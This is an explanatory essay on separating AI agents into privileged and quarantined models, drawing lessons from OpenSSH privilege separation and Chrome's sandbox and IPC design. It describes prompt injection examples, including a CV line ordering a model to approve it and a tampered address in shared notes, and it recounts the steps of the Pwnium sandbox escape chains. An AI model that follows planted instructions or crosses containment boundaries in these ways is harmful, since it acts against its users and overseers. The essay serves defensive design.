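# The channel between quarantined and privileged models in AI agents, and what browser sandbox escapes teach about it

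## What prompt injection, sandboxes and return channels are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects each action and ordinary software carries it out. Agents read email, browse the web, edit files and make payments for their users, and much of what they read comes from strangers. A stranger can plant instructions in that material that the model follows as if its user had written them. Security researchers have called this prompt injection since 2022, and no developer has made a model immune to it.

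One response to prompt injection is to split the agent into two models. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, and its designers try to keep all untrusted text away from it. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, has no tools, and is assumed to be under an attacker's control from the start. The software developer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The quarantined model still has to pass results to the privileged one, and whatever carries them is the return channel. Web browsers have relied on a similar split since 2008, with one program handling web pages and a more trusted one acting for it. Attackers have repeatedly used the messages between the two programs to get from the first to the second.

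### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) described the basic cycle of an agent using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent first assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces text, which is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the software around it runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

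*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a small formal model of this loop. It treats the language model as a function that takes the messages so far and the list of tools, and returns either a tool's name with its arguments or a reply. The application controls whether a requested call runs, so ordinary software can block an unsafe one. Every message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool), but the software joins all the messages into a single string before the model reads them, so a web page that a tool has just fetched sits in the same string as the user's request.

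### Why text can redirect an agent

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases with parameterised queries, which prevent the database engine from treating a customer's name as a command, whatever the customer types. Language models have no equivalent. As David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Nothing in that process marks one passage as an instruction and another as material to work on. In the article's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply, even though the candidate had no access to the system and only sent in a document.

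Developers have tried to prevent prompt injection by training models to favour their real instructions, marking untrusted passages, and filtering for known attack phrases. David C regards the first two as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He considers the third close to hopeless because an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion that con artists use on people. Such attacks are hard to filter because their requests look plausible.

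Training has still helped a good deal. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, against 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. These rates are low, but zero successes in 129 independent trials would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 2.3%, and real attackers choose their attempts instead of drawing them from a test set. A month earlier, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quoted Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that ranks software risks, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem". Even a low success rate may be too high for an agent that can move money.

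### Bob's document

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the budget document. Bob's email address is in the notes from last week's meeting, a shared file that every participant can edit. The assistant has to open the notes, find the address, fetch the document and send it.

Someone who edits the notes might add a sentence that the model takes for an order, so that the assistant does something the user never asked for, such as sending a different file. This changes the agent's control flow, meaning which actions it takes. Or they might replace Bob's address with another one. The assistant then carries out the four steps the user wanted, in the right order, but sends the document to the wrong person. This changes the data flow, meaning which values the actions use, but not the control flow.

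Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, make the same distinction with an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account. The agent can follow a correct plan and still pay the wrong party, and they point out that such an attack needs no malicious instruction. This limits how much protection can be inferred from the test results above. A model that had learned to ignore every planted command would still send the budget to the altered address, because the notes contain no command.

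It also limits what planning ahead can achieve. An agent that fixes its four steps before opening the notes protects its control flow but not the address. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one fixed final response solve it whatever the stored data contain, and data dependent otherwise. Their example of a dependent task is completing everything due today in a to-do app, where the agent cannot know which tools it needs until it reads the list. Bob's task is also dependent under this definition, because a different address makes a different call. But it is a much milder case, because only one argument varies, while in the to-do task the untrusted text has to shape the plan itself.

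An attacker can also interfere without adding an action or changing an address. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an analysis of how agents leak information through tool calls, notes that injected text can alter how a model interprets the results of earlier calls, as well as which tool it chooses and which arguments it passes. *SPILLWAY* (2026) counts it as a security event when an agent sends injected content to a legitimate recipient, for example when Bob's email reaches the right address but contains the attacker's text. Even a read-only request can leak private data if the address contains it. In the threat model of *Flowsh* (2026), an attacker who runs a web server learns every address that the agent requests from it.

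Forbidding untrusted values in important actions would stop the false address, but it would also block some legitimate tasks. Girrens and Wang tested a similar rule on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with attacks built in. The attack success rate (the share of test attacks that achieve their aim) fell to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Many useful tasks, like the one involving Bob's document, need a value from a source the user does not control.

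### Sandboxes and the messages that cross them

A sandbox restricts what a program can do, even if the program turns out to be hostile. *Sandbox*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, describes the aim as hard guarantees about what a piece of code can do whatever its inputs. Chromium's engineers consider it nearly impossible to reason about the combined behaviour of everything in a browser, so they assume that sandboxed code is malicious almost from the moment it starts and have the operating system deny it access to nearly everything. On Windows, the renderer (the sandboxed program that handles web pages) has so few permissions that it can open almost no existing file or other resource on the machine.

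The renderer cannot open anything itself, so it sends requests to the browser process, the trusted program that acts on its behalf. It does this through inter-process communication, or IPC, which is the exchange of messages between separate programs on one computer. The browser process checks each request for a restricted operation against a policy, then carries it out, carries out a modified version, or refuses. One sample rule lets a sandboxed program open files in one folder if their names match a pattern, for reading only. The sandboxed side has its own copy of the policy, which saves unnecessary messages, but Chromium's engineers do not count that copy as a security measure. Hostile code could skip the check on the sandboxed side, so security depends on the check in the browser process.

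Both programs need to know in advance what a message can contain, so a message schema defines in writing which messages exist, which fields they have and which values are allowed. Chromium's developers write theirs in interface definition files. Chromium's *The browser process should not handle messages from web content* requires all communication out of the renderer to go through these files so that security reviewers can examine it. Any such communication could allow a sandbox escape, in which an attacker who controls the renderer acts outside it.

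Agents' tools also have schemas, and how much a schema protects depends on how much its fields can hold. In the definitions Bolin prints, a weather tool requires a latitude and a longitude, and a shell tool requires a command. Software can check calls to both tools equally strictly, but coordinates can only specify a place, while the command field can hold nearly anything a person could type at a command line.

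### The confused deputy

The trusted program can also do harm when a message fits the schema. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the classic account of this problem, describes a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and when a user gave the compiler the name of the billing file, it wrote debugging output over the records and they were lost. A program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority is now called a "confused deputy".

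Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could reject files in other people's directories, but users have good reasons to write there. It could reject its own directory by name, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users have legitimate access to the directory. It could reject the billing file, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to keep extending the list. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own special permission, and could not specify which one it meant to use for a given write. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user without access to the billing file would have had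 no token for it to give the compiler, and so could not have directed the compiler's output there.

David C applies the idea to language models, but argues that they are harder to fix. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a model is "inherently confusable", so designers should concentrate on limiting what a confused model can do. The article recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If this rule were applied strictly, an assistant that has read the meeting notes could do only what the least trusted editor of those notes may do, so Bob would not get his document.

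### Form, meaning and authority

Hardy's compiler received a valid file name for a real file. A message can be valid even if the receiver should not act on it, so it helps to divide the checks into three.

A post office clerk who receives a request to redirect someone's mail can make three checks. The check of form is whether the request is complete and the postcode has the right number of characters. The check of meaning is whether the new address exists and the person is really moving there. The check of authority is whether the signature belongs to that person or to someone entitled to act for them. A neighbour who wanted to collect another household's letters could pass the check of form by filling in the request correctly.

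Browsers face this problem with downloads. If a renderer asks the browser process to save a file, the path it supplies may be well formed and still point to a settings file that the user's computer will later run. Under Chromium's guidance, the browser process should shut down the renderer if the supplied name includes a folder, since an uncompromised renderer would not include one. Otherwise, it should clean up the name and add a folder of its own choosing, so that the renderer has no say in where the file goes. When a renderer does have to name something sensitive, such as a file or a website's data, Chromium's *Mojo “Style” Guide* requires the browser process to check whether that renderer may read it. If not, the browser process ignores the message and ends the renderer.

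In Bob's case, software can easily check that a string from the notes has the form of an email address. Whether it is Bob's address is a question of meaning, which a company directory might settle. Authority is harder to settle, because the user wanted the assistant to take the address from the notes, and so gave the people who edit them some say over where the document goes. How much say they have is a matter of policy. *SPILLWAY* requires any recipient address the user did not supply to come from a dedicated identity field in a trusted tool's output, and not to appear in free text as well, unless a rule for delegated cases covers it. Without such a rule, an address typed into the notes would fail.

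### What comes back from quarantine

Suppose whoever edited the notes in Bob's case fully controls the quarantined model. That model cannot send mail or open files; it can only return output to the privileged model. If the output is free text, it may carry new instructions, and separating the two models has achieved very little. Restricting the channel to an email address leaves far less room for instructions, but the address may still be the attacker's.

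The return can also be delayed. In Girrens and Wang's invoice example, the agent reads a hostile document on Monday and stores the details, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay. If the agent then puts the stored text in front of its planner, it has opened a return channel through its memory.

Once designers assume that the quarantined side is hostile, security depends on what that side can send back and what the receiver does with it. Chromium's guidance is to treat data from a less trusted program as if a malicious adversary had generated it, and to validate it before acting on it. In an agent, it is hard to make the channel narrow enough, and the checks on it strong enough, that an adversary gains nothing while the agent can still get Bob his document.

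## Programs split by privilege, 2003 to 2012

In 2008, Chrome's designers compared their browser's architecture to that of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. OpenSSH had once handled each connection as the superuser, the Unix account with unlimited rights. It needed those rights for only a few jobs, such as proving the server's identity with a secret key. But all of its code ran with them, so an error in the part that read a stranger's network packets could let the stranger take control of the whole machine, sometimes before any login.

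### The OpenSSH monitor

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split the work of each connection between two processes. A small monitor keeps the superuser's rights, and an unprivileged child handles all the network traffic. Until the user has logged in, the only directory the child can access is an empty one in which it cannot create files. To get anything done that requires privilege, the child sends the monitor a request that starts with a length and a number for the request type.

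The monitor accepts different requests at different stages of the login. At first, the child can request only the mathematical parameters of the key exchange, which are in a file it cannot open, and the signature that proves the server's identity. After the key exchange, it can request only a check that a username is valid, and after that, a check of a password or public key. It can make each of the first three requests only once, and the monitor terminates if it receives a request that the current stage does not allow. An ordinary operating-system sandbox could not enforce these rules because it has no record of whether a user has logged in.

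Provos and colleagues also limited what the monitor's answers reveal to the child. The child never receives the server's private key. It submits a hash (a short digest of the data exchanged so far) and gets back a signature, so an attacker who took over the child might obtain a signature but could not steal the key. The monitor also determines independently whether a login has succeeded. When it issues a challenge, it stores the challenge and checks the response against it.

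The hand-over at login was harder to design. The child now has to take on the user's identity, but on Unix only a superuser process can do that. So the child passes its state to the monitor and exits, and the monitor starts a new child with the user's rights. Some of that state is packed data, and an attacker may have controlled the child that sent it. The monitor leaves the unpacking to the new child, because a privileged program can carry hostile data quite safely if it doesn't interpret it.

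After the split, 17,589 lines of code ran without privilege and 8,391 ran with it, counting the outside libraries that OpenSSH uses. The unprivileged share was 67.7%, or about 75% excluding those libraries. Provos and colleagues estimated from this that two thirds of future programming errors would not give an attacker extra rights. They called the estimate back-of-the-envelope, since it depends on errors being spread fairly evenly through the code.

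Better evidence for splitting OpenSSH into privileged and unprivileged processes came from five real flaws, each of which could have given an attacker superuser rights. The split would have contained all five, including one in zlib, a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own source would have covered. It slowed logins negligibly, from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds with compression.

But these five cases could not test the new interface between the child and the monitor, because the flaws were all in code that predated it. Provos and colleagues recognised that the interface was "a venue of attack" and said it should be carefully audited. Sun's SSH team accepted the concept but disagreed with the design, and wrote that the monitor's smaller protocol was "hopefully" less likely to contain exploitable bugs. OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory.

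### Chrome's split

A browser is harder to divide, because the renderer, the part that handles untrusted material, needs much more from the privileged part. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis also required existing websites to work without changes, so the renderer had to keep every ability that a site might depend on.

To display a page, the renderer draws an image in memory and sends it to the browser process, which copies it into the window. The browser process receives keystrokes first and forwards them to the renderer only if the user is typing into the page. The renderer can request any ordinary web address, but the browser process stops most renderers from requesting files on the user's disk. The browser process also chooses the folder for downloads and refuses some file names that Windows treats specially.

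Uploads get a stricter rule. The renderer can upload only a file that the user has dragged onto the page or picked in a dialog the browser process displays. This resembles the capabilities Hardy preferred, because choosing a file also grants permission to read it. The permission is fairly broad, though, since it lasts as long as the renderer does and lets the renderer send the file to any website.

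Barth and colleagues also describe a case in which the browser process needs data from the renderer. To show a site's icon, the browser process downloads the image file but sends it to a renderer for decoding, because image decoders have often had security flaws. The renderer returns an uncompressed grid of pixels. A compromised renderer could return the wrong picture, but the browser process avoids running a complicated decoder on an untrusted file.

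The design was meant to stop an attacker who fully controlled a renderer from installing lasting malware, recording keystrokes in other programs or reading the user's files. It did not aim to protect websites from one another. Such an attacker could read the cookies of every site and the passwords saved in the browser, and could reach servers behind a company's firewall. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox by default, with the user's full rights, because existing plug-ins were written to run with those rights.

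Most of these gaps were left open to stay compatible with existing websites. Before Chrome's first public release, Barth and colleagues found that a library in the renderer let web pages pull in content from addresses they should not have been able to read. The renderer passed these requests to the browser process unchecked. The browser process refused requests for local files, using a check its designers had written before they knew of the flaw, but it carried out requests for other websites. Blocking those too would have stopped pages from showing images hosted on other sites.

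### Counting flaws in 2008

Barth and colleagues estimated the value of the split from the 129 security flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari patched between July 2007 and July 2008. For each flaw, they worked out which part of Chromium it would have been in.

| | All flaws | Flaws that let an attacker run any code |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | 87 | 38 |
| Browser process | 33 | 11 |
| Unclassified | 9 | 5 |
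| Total | 129 | 54 |

The renderer would have contained 67.4% of all the flaws and 70.4% of the most serious ones. Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) rounded the second figure to "about 70%" on Chromium's blog that September and cautioned that the number of flaws is not an ideal measure of security.

The 11 serious flaws on the browser side are a small sample, but they are more informative about the boundary. Eight came from insufficiently checked inputs to operating-system calls, not from memory errors. Barth and colleagues concluded that sandboxing more of the browser would add little security, because some part of it must eventually make those calls. Preventing such flaws would take other techniques.

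The browser process was also still large. It had about 700,000 lines of code and the renderer had about a million, so roughly 41% of Chromium's code remained privileged, compared with 32% of OpenSSH's. Chromium had more than eighty times as much privileged code as OpenSSH.

The 70% estimate also treats each flaw separately. It counts a renderer flaw as mitigated because an attacker who exploits it can still make only the requests that the browser process accepts. That is reasonable if the attacker has only one flaw, but an attacker who can also exploit a flaw in how the browser process handles those requests may still escape the sandbox.

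### The Pwnium escapes of March 2012

In March 2012 Google ran Pwnium, a contest to break into Chrome. ITBusiness.ca reported a prize pool of up to $1 million, with $60,000 for an attack that used only flaws in Chrome's own code. Two entries succeeded, one from Sergey Glazunov, who regularly found Chrome bugs, and one from a contestant known as Pinkie Pie.

After the 2008 paper, Chrome added an extension system in 2009 and a separate graphics process, usually called the GPU process, in 2010, according to Ren's *The Evolution of Chrome Security Architecture*. Pinkie Pie's entry went through both, combining six flaws that Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012) describes in order. The attack began in Native Client, a system for running compiled code in a sandbox even tighter than the renderer's.

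| What Chrome failed to check | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|
| Whether a preloaded page could run Native Client code, which Chrome reserved for installed extensions and apps | None that gave the attacker more rights |
| Whether a buffer in a graphics command was large enough | From the Native Client process to the GPU process |
| Whether the program connecting to a new renderer's message channel was that renderer | From the GPU process to the browser process, posing as a renderer |
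| Whether an ordinary renderer could open a page that runs in a privileged renderer | From an ordinary renderer to a privileged one |
| Whether the extension manager's renderer could choose where an extension loads from | From a privileged renderer to the browser process |
| Whether the user had agreed to install an extension containing a plug-in | From the browser to the user's full account |

Of the links that crossed a boundary, only the one involving graphics commands exploited a missing check on form. The others exploited missing checks on authority, including checks on who was sending a message. For example, the extension's load path could be valid, but only the browser process should have been able to set it. The chain ended with a plug-in running outside the sandbox, as the 2008 design allowed. Google had fixed all six flaws by the time it published this account.

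Glazunov's entry involved no memory corruption, so writing Chrome in a memory-safe language would not have stopped it. Chromium Blog's *A Tale Of Two Pwnies (Part 2)* (2012) counts 14 "bugs, quirks and missed hardening opportunities", though it notes that it is easy to lose count. Many involved the boundaries between web pages, which the renderer enforced. The important crossing into the browser process involved Chrome's built-in pages, such as the downloads page.

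These pages have powers that ordinary web pages lack. The browser process grants these powers to a renderer only after a top-level navigation to a built-in page, which loads the page as the main content of a window. Glazunov found a way for an attacker's script to cause such a navigation, and the browser process then granted limited privileges to the renderer running the script. The browser process had correctly detected that a built-in page was opening, but had not verified that the script was allowed to open it.

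The last step of the chain used the download page's own functions to save and run a program. That made the page a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Google fixed the flaws and made the built-in pages harder to abuse.

Both entries relied on the flaw that let an ordinary renderer open a privileged page. Chrome had kept its privileged pages in separate renderers since 2008, but this did little good if a web page could open a privileged page and then use another flaw to exploit it.

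### One renderer flaw and one message flaw

Google held a second contest in Kuala Lumpur that October, and Pinkie Pie won again with a much shorter chain. Evans's *Pwnium 2* (2012) explains that one flaw in the handling of a graphics format gave control of the renderer, and a second, in the IPC layer, allowed an escape from the sandbox. Chrome Releases' *Stable Channel Update* (2012) lists the second as an "IPC arbitrary file write", which an attacker with access to a renderer could use to write to arbitrary files, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2012-5376 (GCVE-0-2012-5376)* (2012).

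This was one of the main things the 2008 design was supposed to prevent. A single flaw in the messages undid that protection, even though the operating system still denied the renderer direct access.

Three prize-winning entries are too few to show how common such flaws were, and the two chains from March suggest that escaping from Chrome could take a great deal of work. Google also responded quickly, blocking both March attacks within 24 hours and starting to send out a fix less than 10 hours after the October contest ended. But the number of flaws an attacker needed ranged from two to about 14. That number depends much more on what the interface will do for a renderer that is already hostile than on the share of flaws that fall inside the sandbox, which was the main measure in 2008.

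Around the time of the second Pwnium contest, Chromium's developers began to treat IPC messages as a security risk. In *Chrome security team IPC message owners*, Sepez proposed putting members of the security team in charge of the files that define the messages. Under the new rule, changes to IPC messages "require a security review to avoid introducing new sandbox escapes". Sepez does not mention Pwnium in the description, so the contest may not have been the reason.

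The rule identified these files by the ending of their names and missed some. *Make security team OWNERS for all IPC ... files* (June 2013) extended the rule to message files with other endings, including some for Android and for internal messages.

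## How browsers came to define and check their messages

The message files that Chromium's security team began reviewing in 2012 were lists of C++ macros. To let a renderer send the browser process a web address and an integer, a developer wrote one line with the message's name and the two types, as Chromium's *Inter-process Communication (IPC)* shows. Chromium already had code for packing and unpacking common types, but developers wrote it by hand for any new type. In each class that received messages, they also wrote a table matching messages to functions.

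Each pair of connected processes shared one channel, which Chromium's *Converting Legacy Chrome IPC To Mojo* calls "One Big Pipe". The sender put a number, called a routing ID, in a message to show which tab or frame it concerned. Chromium's *Security Tips for IPC* warned that a compromised process can always send a different valid ID, so the receiver should not treat an ID as proof of the sender's identity. It also advised against using an older macro for fixed lists of choices, because the macro's code accepted values not on the list.

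### From macros to Mojo

*IPC::Message is deprecated* (Rockot, 2016) told Chromium's developers to write all new messages in a replacement system called Mojo. A developer describes an interface in a small definition language, Mojom. An interface is a group of related messages, each with its arguments and, where needed, a reply. A generator then produces C++, Java or JavaScript code that packs, unpacks and checks the messages. Each connection to an interface has its own pipe, so messages don't need routing IDs.

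Most of Rockot's reasons were about convenience, and some of the security engineers who replied were uneasy. Daniel Cheng asked whether changes to Mojo interfaces would get a security review, and what would replace the old system's shared validation code. Another engineer, Will, wrote that IPC had been "one of the major techniques for attackers to escape our sandbox" and suggested finishing the review process and the replacement validation code before deprecating anything. Rockot disagreed, arguing that the main risk was developers' lack of experience with the new system, which waiting would only prolong. Rockot did point out one new hazard. Pipes are easy to pass around, so developers would have to think harder about where each one ends up.

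The conversion took years. Igalia, a software company that worked on it, reports in *The progress of the legacy IPC migration in Chromium* that there were about 450 old messages in January 2020. By the end of March 2021, Igalia had reduced the number in Chromium's central "content" layer to 3, with another 150 elsewhere. A later Chromium change, *Remove dependence on IPC::Message from content/ tests*, describes the old top-level message as no longer strictly necessary in Chrome, although some of the old packing code remains.

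Separate pipes also removed an ordering guarantee that some code had relied on. Messages in the single channel arrived in the order they were sent, but Mojo does not preserve order between independent pipes. After Igalia converted one group of test messages, tests began to fail unpredictably because they sometimes finished before all their logs had arrived. The fix was a Mojo feature that lets several interfaces share a pipe.

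### What the generated code checks

The generated code checks every message before the receiving function runs. If a message fails, the function never receives it and the connection reports an error. According to Chromium's *Mojom Interface Definition Language (IDL)*, this gives all interfaces the same basic validation without relying on developers and reviewers to remember it.

| In the definition | What the generated code checks | What the engineer still has to check |
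|---|---|---|
| A required field | That it has a value | Whether the value makes sense |
| A choice from a fixed list (an enum) | That the value is on the list | Whether this sender may choose it, and whether the receiving code can handle it |
| An array of fixed length | That it has the right number of elements | The elements' values, if they are numbers used as sizes or positions |
| A handle, meaning a reference to an open file, a pipe or a similar resource | That it is present, unless the field is optional | Whether the process at the other end should have it |
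| The list of methods | That the requested method exists | Whether this is the right moment to call it |

Developers can switch off the check on an enum's list of values by marking the enum as extensible, so that older code can tolerate values added later. Even with the check on, a value from the list can cause harm. *Mojo/IPC Security Review Reference* (dcheng, ajgo and colleagues, 2022), a guide by Chromium's reviewers, describes a bug in which the list ended with a placeholder that only marked where the real choices stopped. The placeholder passed validation because it was on the list. The receiving code then used it as a position in an array that had room only for the real choices, so it reached past the end. Chromium's style guide now forbids such placeholders, and the reviewers recommend array types that check positions themselves.

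Other errors come from combining values that are each valid. A message might contain a block of data and a number giving its size, and the two might disagree. A width and a height may each be acceptable, but their product may be too large for the integer that stores it, so the program sets aside too little memory. Large messages can also use memory that both processes can write to, which lets the sender change a value after the receiver has checked it. To prevent this, the receiver has to copy the value first and check the copy.

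To avoid repeating such checks in every function, engineers can attach a custom check to a type, and the generated code runs it wherever that type appears in a message. dcheng and colleagues recommend this for images, for example, where the check can confirm that the pixel data is long enough for the stated dimensions. But the check runs without context, so it usually cannot determine whether a particular frame may access data from example.com. That depends on who sent the message and on what information the browser process has about the sender. Mojo can handle nearly all checks of form and a few checks of meaning, but engineers still have to write the checks of authority themselves.

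### Rules for people who write interfaces

Chromium's rules for interface authors assume that an attacker completely controls the renderer. Chromium's *IPC Reviews* compares the browser process to an operating system kernel, and its interfaces to the system calls that untrusted programs can make. Its example is an interface with one method, which takes a web address and returns the cookies for it. Cookies often keep users logged in, so they are valuable to an attacker. A normal renderer showing someone's email would never request their bank's cookies, but a compromised one could, and its request would be well formed.

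The same assumption applies to message order and experimental features. A hostile renderer may call methods repeatedly or in the wrong order. If an experimental feature is turned off in Chrome, the browser process has to enforce that itself. Mozilla's *IPC & remote decoding* likewise tells reviewers of Firefox's media code that the receiver must validate everything and cope with late, missing and duplicate messages.

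The next rule is that the browser process should identify a message's sender by the connection, not by the message's contents. dcheng and colleagues illustrate this with an interface for storing a page's data. In the bad version, the renderer sends the data along with the page's origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port that browsers use to tell websites apart. A hostile renderer can send a false origin. In the good version, each document has its own connection and sends only the data. The browser process gets the origin from its own record of the document at the other end. Chromium regards a method that requires the renderer to supply an origin as "a conceptual error, and quite possibly, a vulnerability".

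This rule became more useful with site isolation, which puts pages from different sites into different renderer processes. Under the 2008 design, an attacker who controlled one renderer could read every site's cookies. With site isolation, the browser process can record which sites each renderer may act for and check requests against that record, using functions such as CanAccessDataForOrigin. *Compromised Renderers* (Anforowicz, 2020) describes what a compromised renderer should still be unable to get. For example, it should not be able to read another site's responses, except for resources such as images and scripts that pages have always been able to include, or responses that the other site has agreed to share. A separate network process blocks forbidden responses before they reach the renderer, and only the browser process can create the objects through which a renderer makes web requests.

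These identity checks depend on accurate records. The Chromium project acknowledges "subtle races" in the function that looks up a frame's current origin. dcheng and colleagues warn that if the object serving a connection outlives its document, the browser process may run its security checks against the wrong origin. They tell developers to use a ready-made class that ties the object's lifetime to the document's.

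Authors should also choose specific types over strings. When an interface passes a string, the sender has to format it the way the receiver will interpret it, and the receiver has to parse it correctly, but the interface definition doesn't specify how to do either. Mojo has separate types for web addresses, lengths of time and file names. The file name type rejects names that contain a folder or are special on a particular operating system. Passing a handle to an open file is often better still, because it avoids names altogether and allows a stricter sandbox.

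Well-chosen types can make some bad messages impossible to write. If a point in space is sent as an array of numbers, the receiver has to check that there are exactly three. If it is sent as a structure with fields for x, y and z, even a hostile sender cannot supply two or four. Similarly, a reply with an optional result and an optional error message could contain both or neither, but a type that holds exactly one of them prevents this.

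Interfaces should be small, because an attacker can call any method that a renderer can call. dcheng and colleagues give the example of a network service that lets any process load web pages and also monitor and change other requests. They would move the monitoring into a separate interface that only a few trusted processes can reach. They also prefer designs that prevent callers from using methods in the wrong order. If a video decoder needs its settings before it can decode anything, the method that accepts the settings can return a new connection for decoding, so that no caller can decode too early. Developers should not add methods before there is code that uses them. Reviewers missed at least one sandbox escape because it was unclear that a new interface would be available to renderers.

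Finally, the browser process should terminate a renderer that sends a message no working renderer would send, such as a download name that includes a folder. Trying to interpret such input only adds places for errors. The browser process must not deliberately crash itself on bad input, because any compromised page could then take down the whole browser. Developers instead call ReportBadMessage, which closes the connection and terminates the renderer. This function does not stop the code that called it, so that code must return immediately afterwards. Chromium calls forgetting to return "surprisingly common".

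A strict response like this is suitable only when an uncompromised renderer cannot send the message. For example, if two processes can briefly have different records of which page is open, a legitimate request may look forged, and the user will lose a working tab.

### The security review

The review that Sepez introduced in 2012 carried over to Mojo. Anyone who changes an interface definition, or the code that converts its types, needs approval from a security reviewer. The reviewer works out which of the two processes is less trustworthy, what new abilities the change would give it, and what would happen if it sent malicious values. dcheng and colleagues advise reading the interface first, then the code that implements it, and then looking for checks that could move from that code into types or separate interfaces. Some of these checks don't prevent any current bug but make a future one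 less likely.

Reviewers often know little about the feature they are reviewing. The guide treats this as normal and suggests asking the author about anything unclear, because it will probably confuse later readers too. For example, if an author says that two lists always have the same length, the reviewer should ask what ensures it.

The review has some gaps. Chromium's tools require approval only for certain files, but a change elsewhere can alter what an existing message does, so developers have to notice such changes and ask for a review. An older mechanism lets Chrome's built-in pages, such as its settings page, send data to the browser process without any interface definition. Those messages do not go through IPC review, although some of these pages have considerable powers. The guide supports its advice with individual bugs, which show that the problems are real but not how many reviewers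 catch.

### The Rule of 2

Even a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a message may object to the code that reads it. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* lists three properties and allows a piece of code to have at most two of them:

- it handles untrustworthy input;
- its language does not prevent memory errors, as with C and C++;
- it runs with high privilege.

Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019 and says it resembles the "lethal trifecta", his warning about AI agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

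The rule is mainly about memory errors. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of the 130 public bugs that Chromium had rated critical were obviously due to memory corruption. Turning a stream of bytes into a structured object is a common source of such errors, because the input determines which path the code takes at each step. Chromium's security team therefore generally refuses new features that have all three properties.

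A developer can remove any one of them. One option is to write the parser in a memory-safe language such as Rust, as Chromium did when it replaced its C++ parser for JSON, a common text format for data. Another is to accept input only from a source whose identity the browser can verify cryptographically. If neither is possible, the developer can move the parsing into a sandboxed process, which sends back the result in a simpler form.

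The Rule of 2 sets out a general method that Chrome's designers were already using for site icons in 2008. The developer defines a new Mojo message type for the information the browser process needs. A sandboxed process then extracts that information from the complex input and sends only the extracted values. An attacker who takes over the sandboxed process can still send only values that fit this simpler type. Chromium describes the difficulty as "finding a sufficiently-trivial grammar, and committing to its limitations".

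The code that unpacks Mojo messages is an exception to the rule. It is written in C++, runs in the browser process and reads data from renderers. Chromium's developers accept this risk because they need the speed, and because automated testing with large numbers of malformed messages works well on this kind of code. Some older code also breaks the rule. On Windows, for example, the process that handles network traffic is written in C++ and does not run in a sandbox by default.

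Following the Rule of 2 does not make the resulting value trustworthy. The Chromium project notes that a file path may unpack safely and still point outside its intended folder, and that text matching a pattern may still be unsafe to use. The rule would have done little about the missing checks on authority in Pinkie Pie's first Pwnium entry.

### An interface for saving a drawing

An invented example shows how these rules fit together. Suppose a drawing website wants to let people save their pictures, and a developer writes this interface for renderers to call:

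```
interface DrawingSaver {
  Save(string site, string path, string format,
       array<uint8> contents);
};
```

The generated code would check that the message has all four fields and little else. A hostile renderer could name any site and any location on the disk. Following Chromium's rules, the developer might replace it with this:

```
enum ImageFormat { kPng, kJpeg };

interface DrawingSaver {
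  Save(mojo_base.mojom.BaseFileName name, ImageFormat format,
       array<uint8> contents) => (bool saved);
};
```

The message no longer includes the site, because each document gets its own connection and the browser process knows which site the document belongs to. The message contains a file name instead of a path, and the browser process chooses the folder. The format is now a choice from a list, which the browser process uses to add the right file extension. The contents are still raw bytes, but the browser process writes them to disk without interpreting them, so it needs no parser.

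| What a hostile renderer might send | Kind of check | Where it happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A format that is not on the list | Form | Generated code | The function never runs |
| A name that includes a folder | Form | The file-name type | The function never runs |
| Something other than an image, labelled as a PNG | Meaning | The Save function | The file gets an image's ending, so the computer treats it as a picture |
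| A real drawing that the user has not agreed to save | Authority | The Save function, using the browser process's own records | The browser process writes nothing |

This check of meaning is weak because the browser process never verifies that the bytes are an image. A stricter version could send the bytes to a sandboxed process for decoding, get back a grid of pixels, and create a new image file from them. This would take longer, but it would guarantee that the file is an image, though the image could still be misleading.

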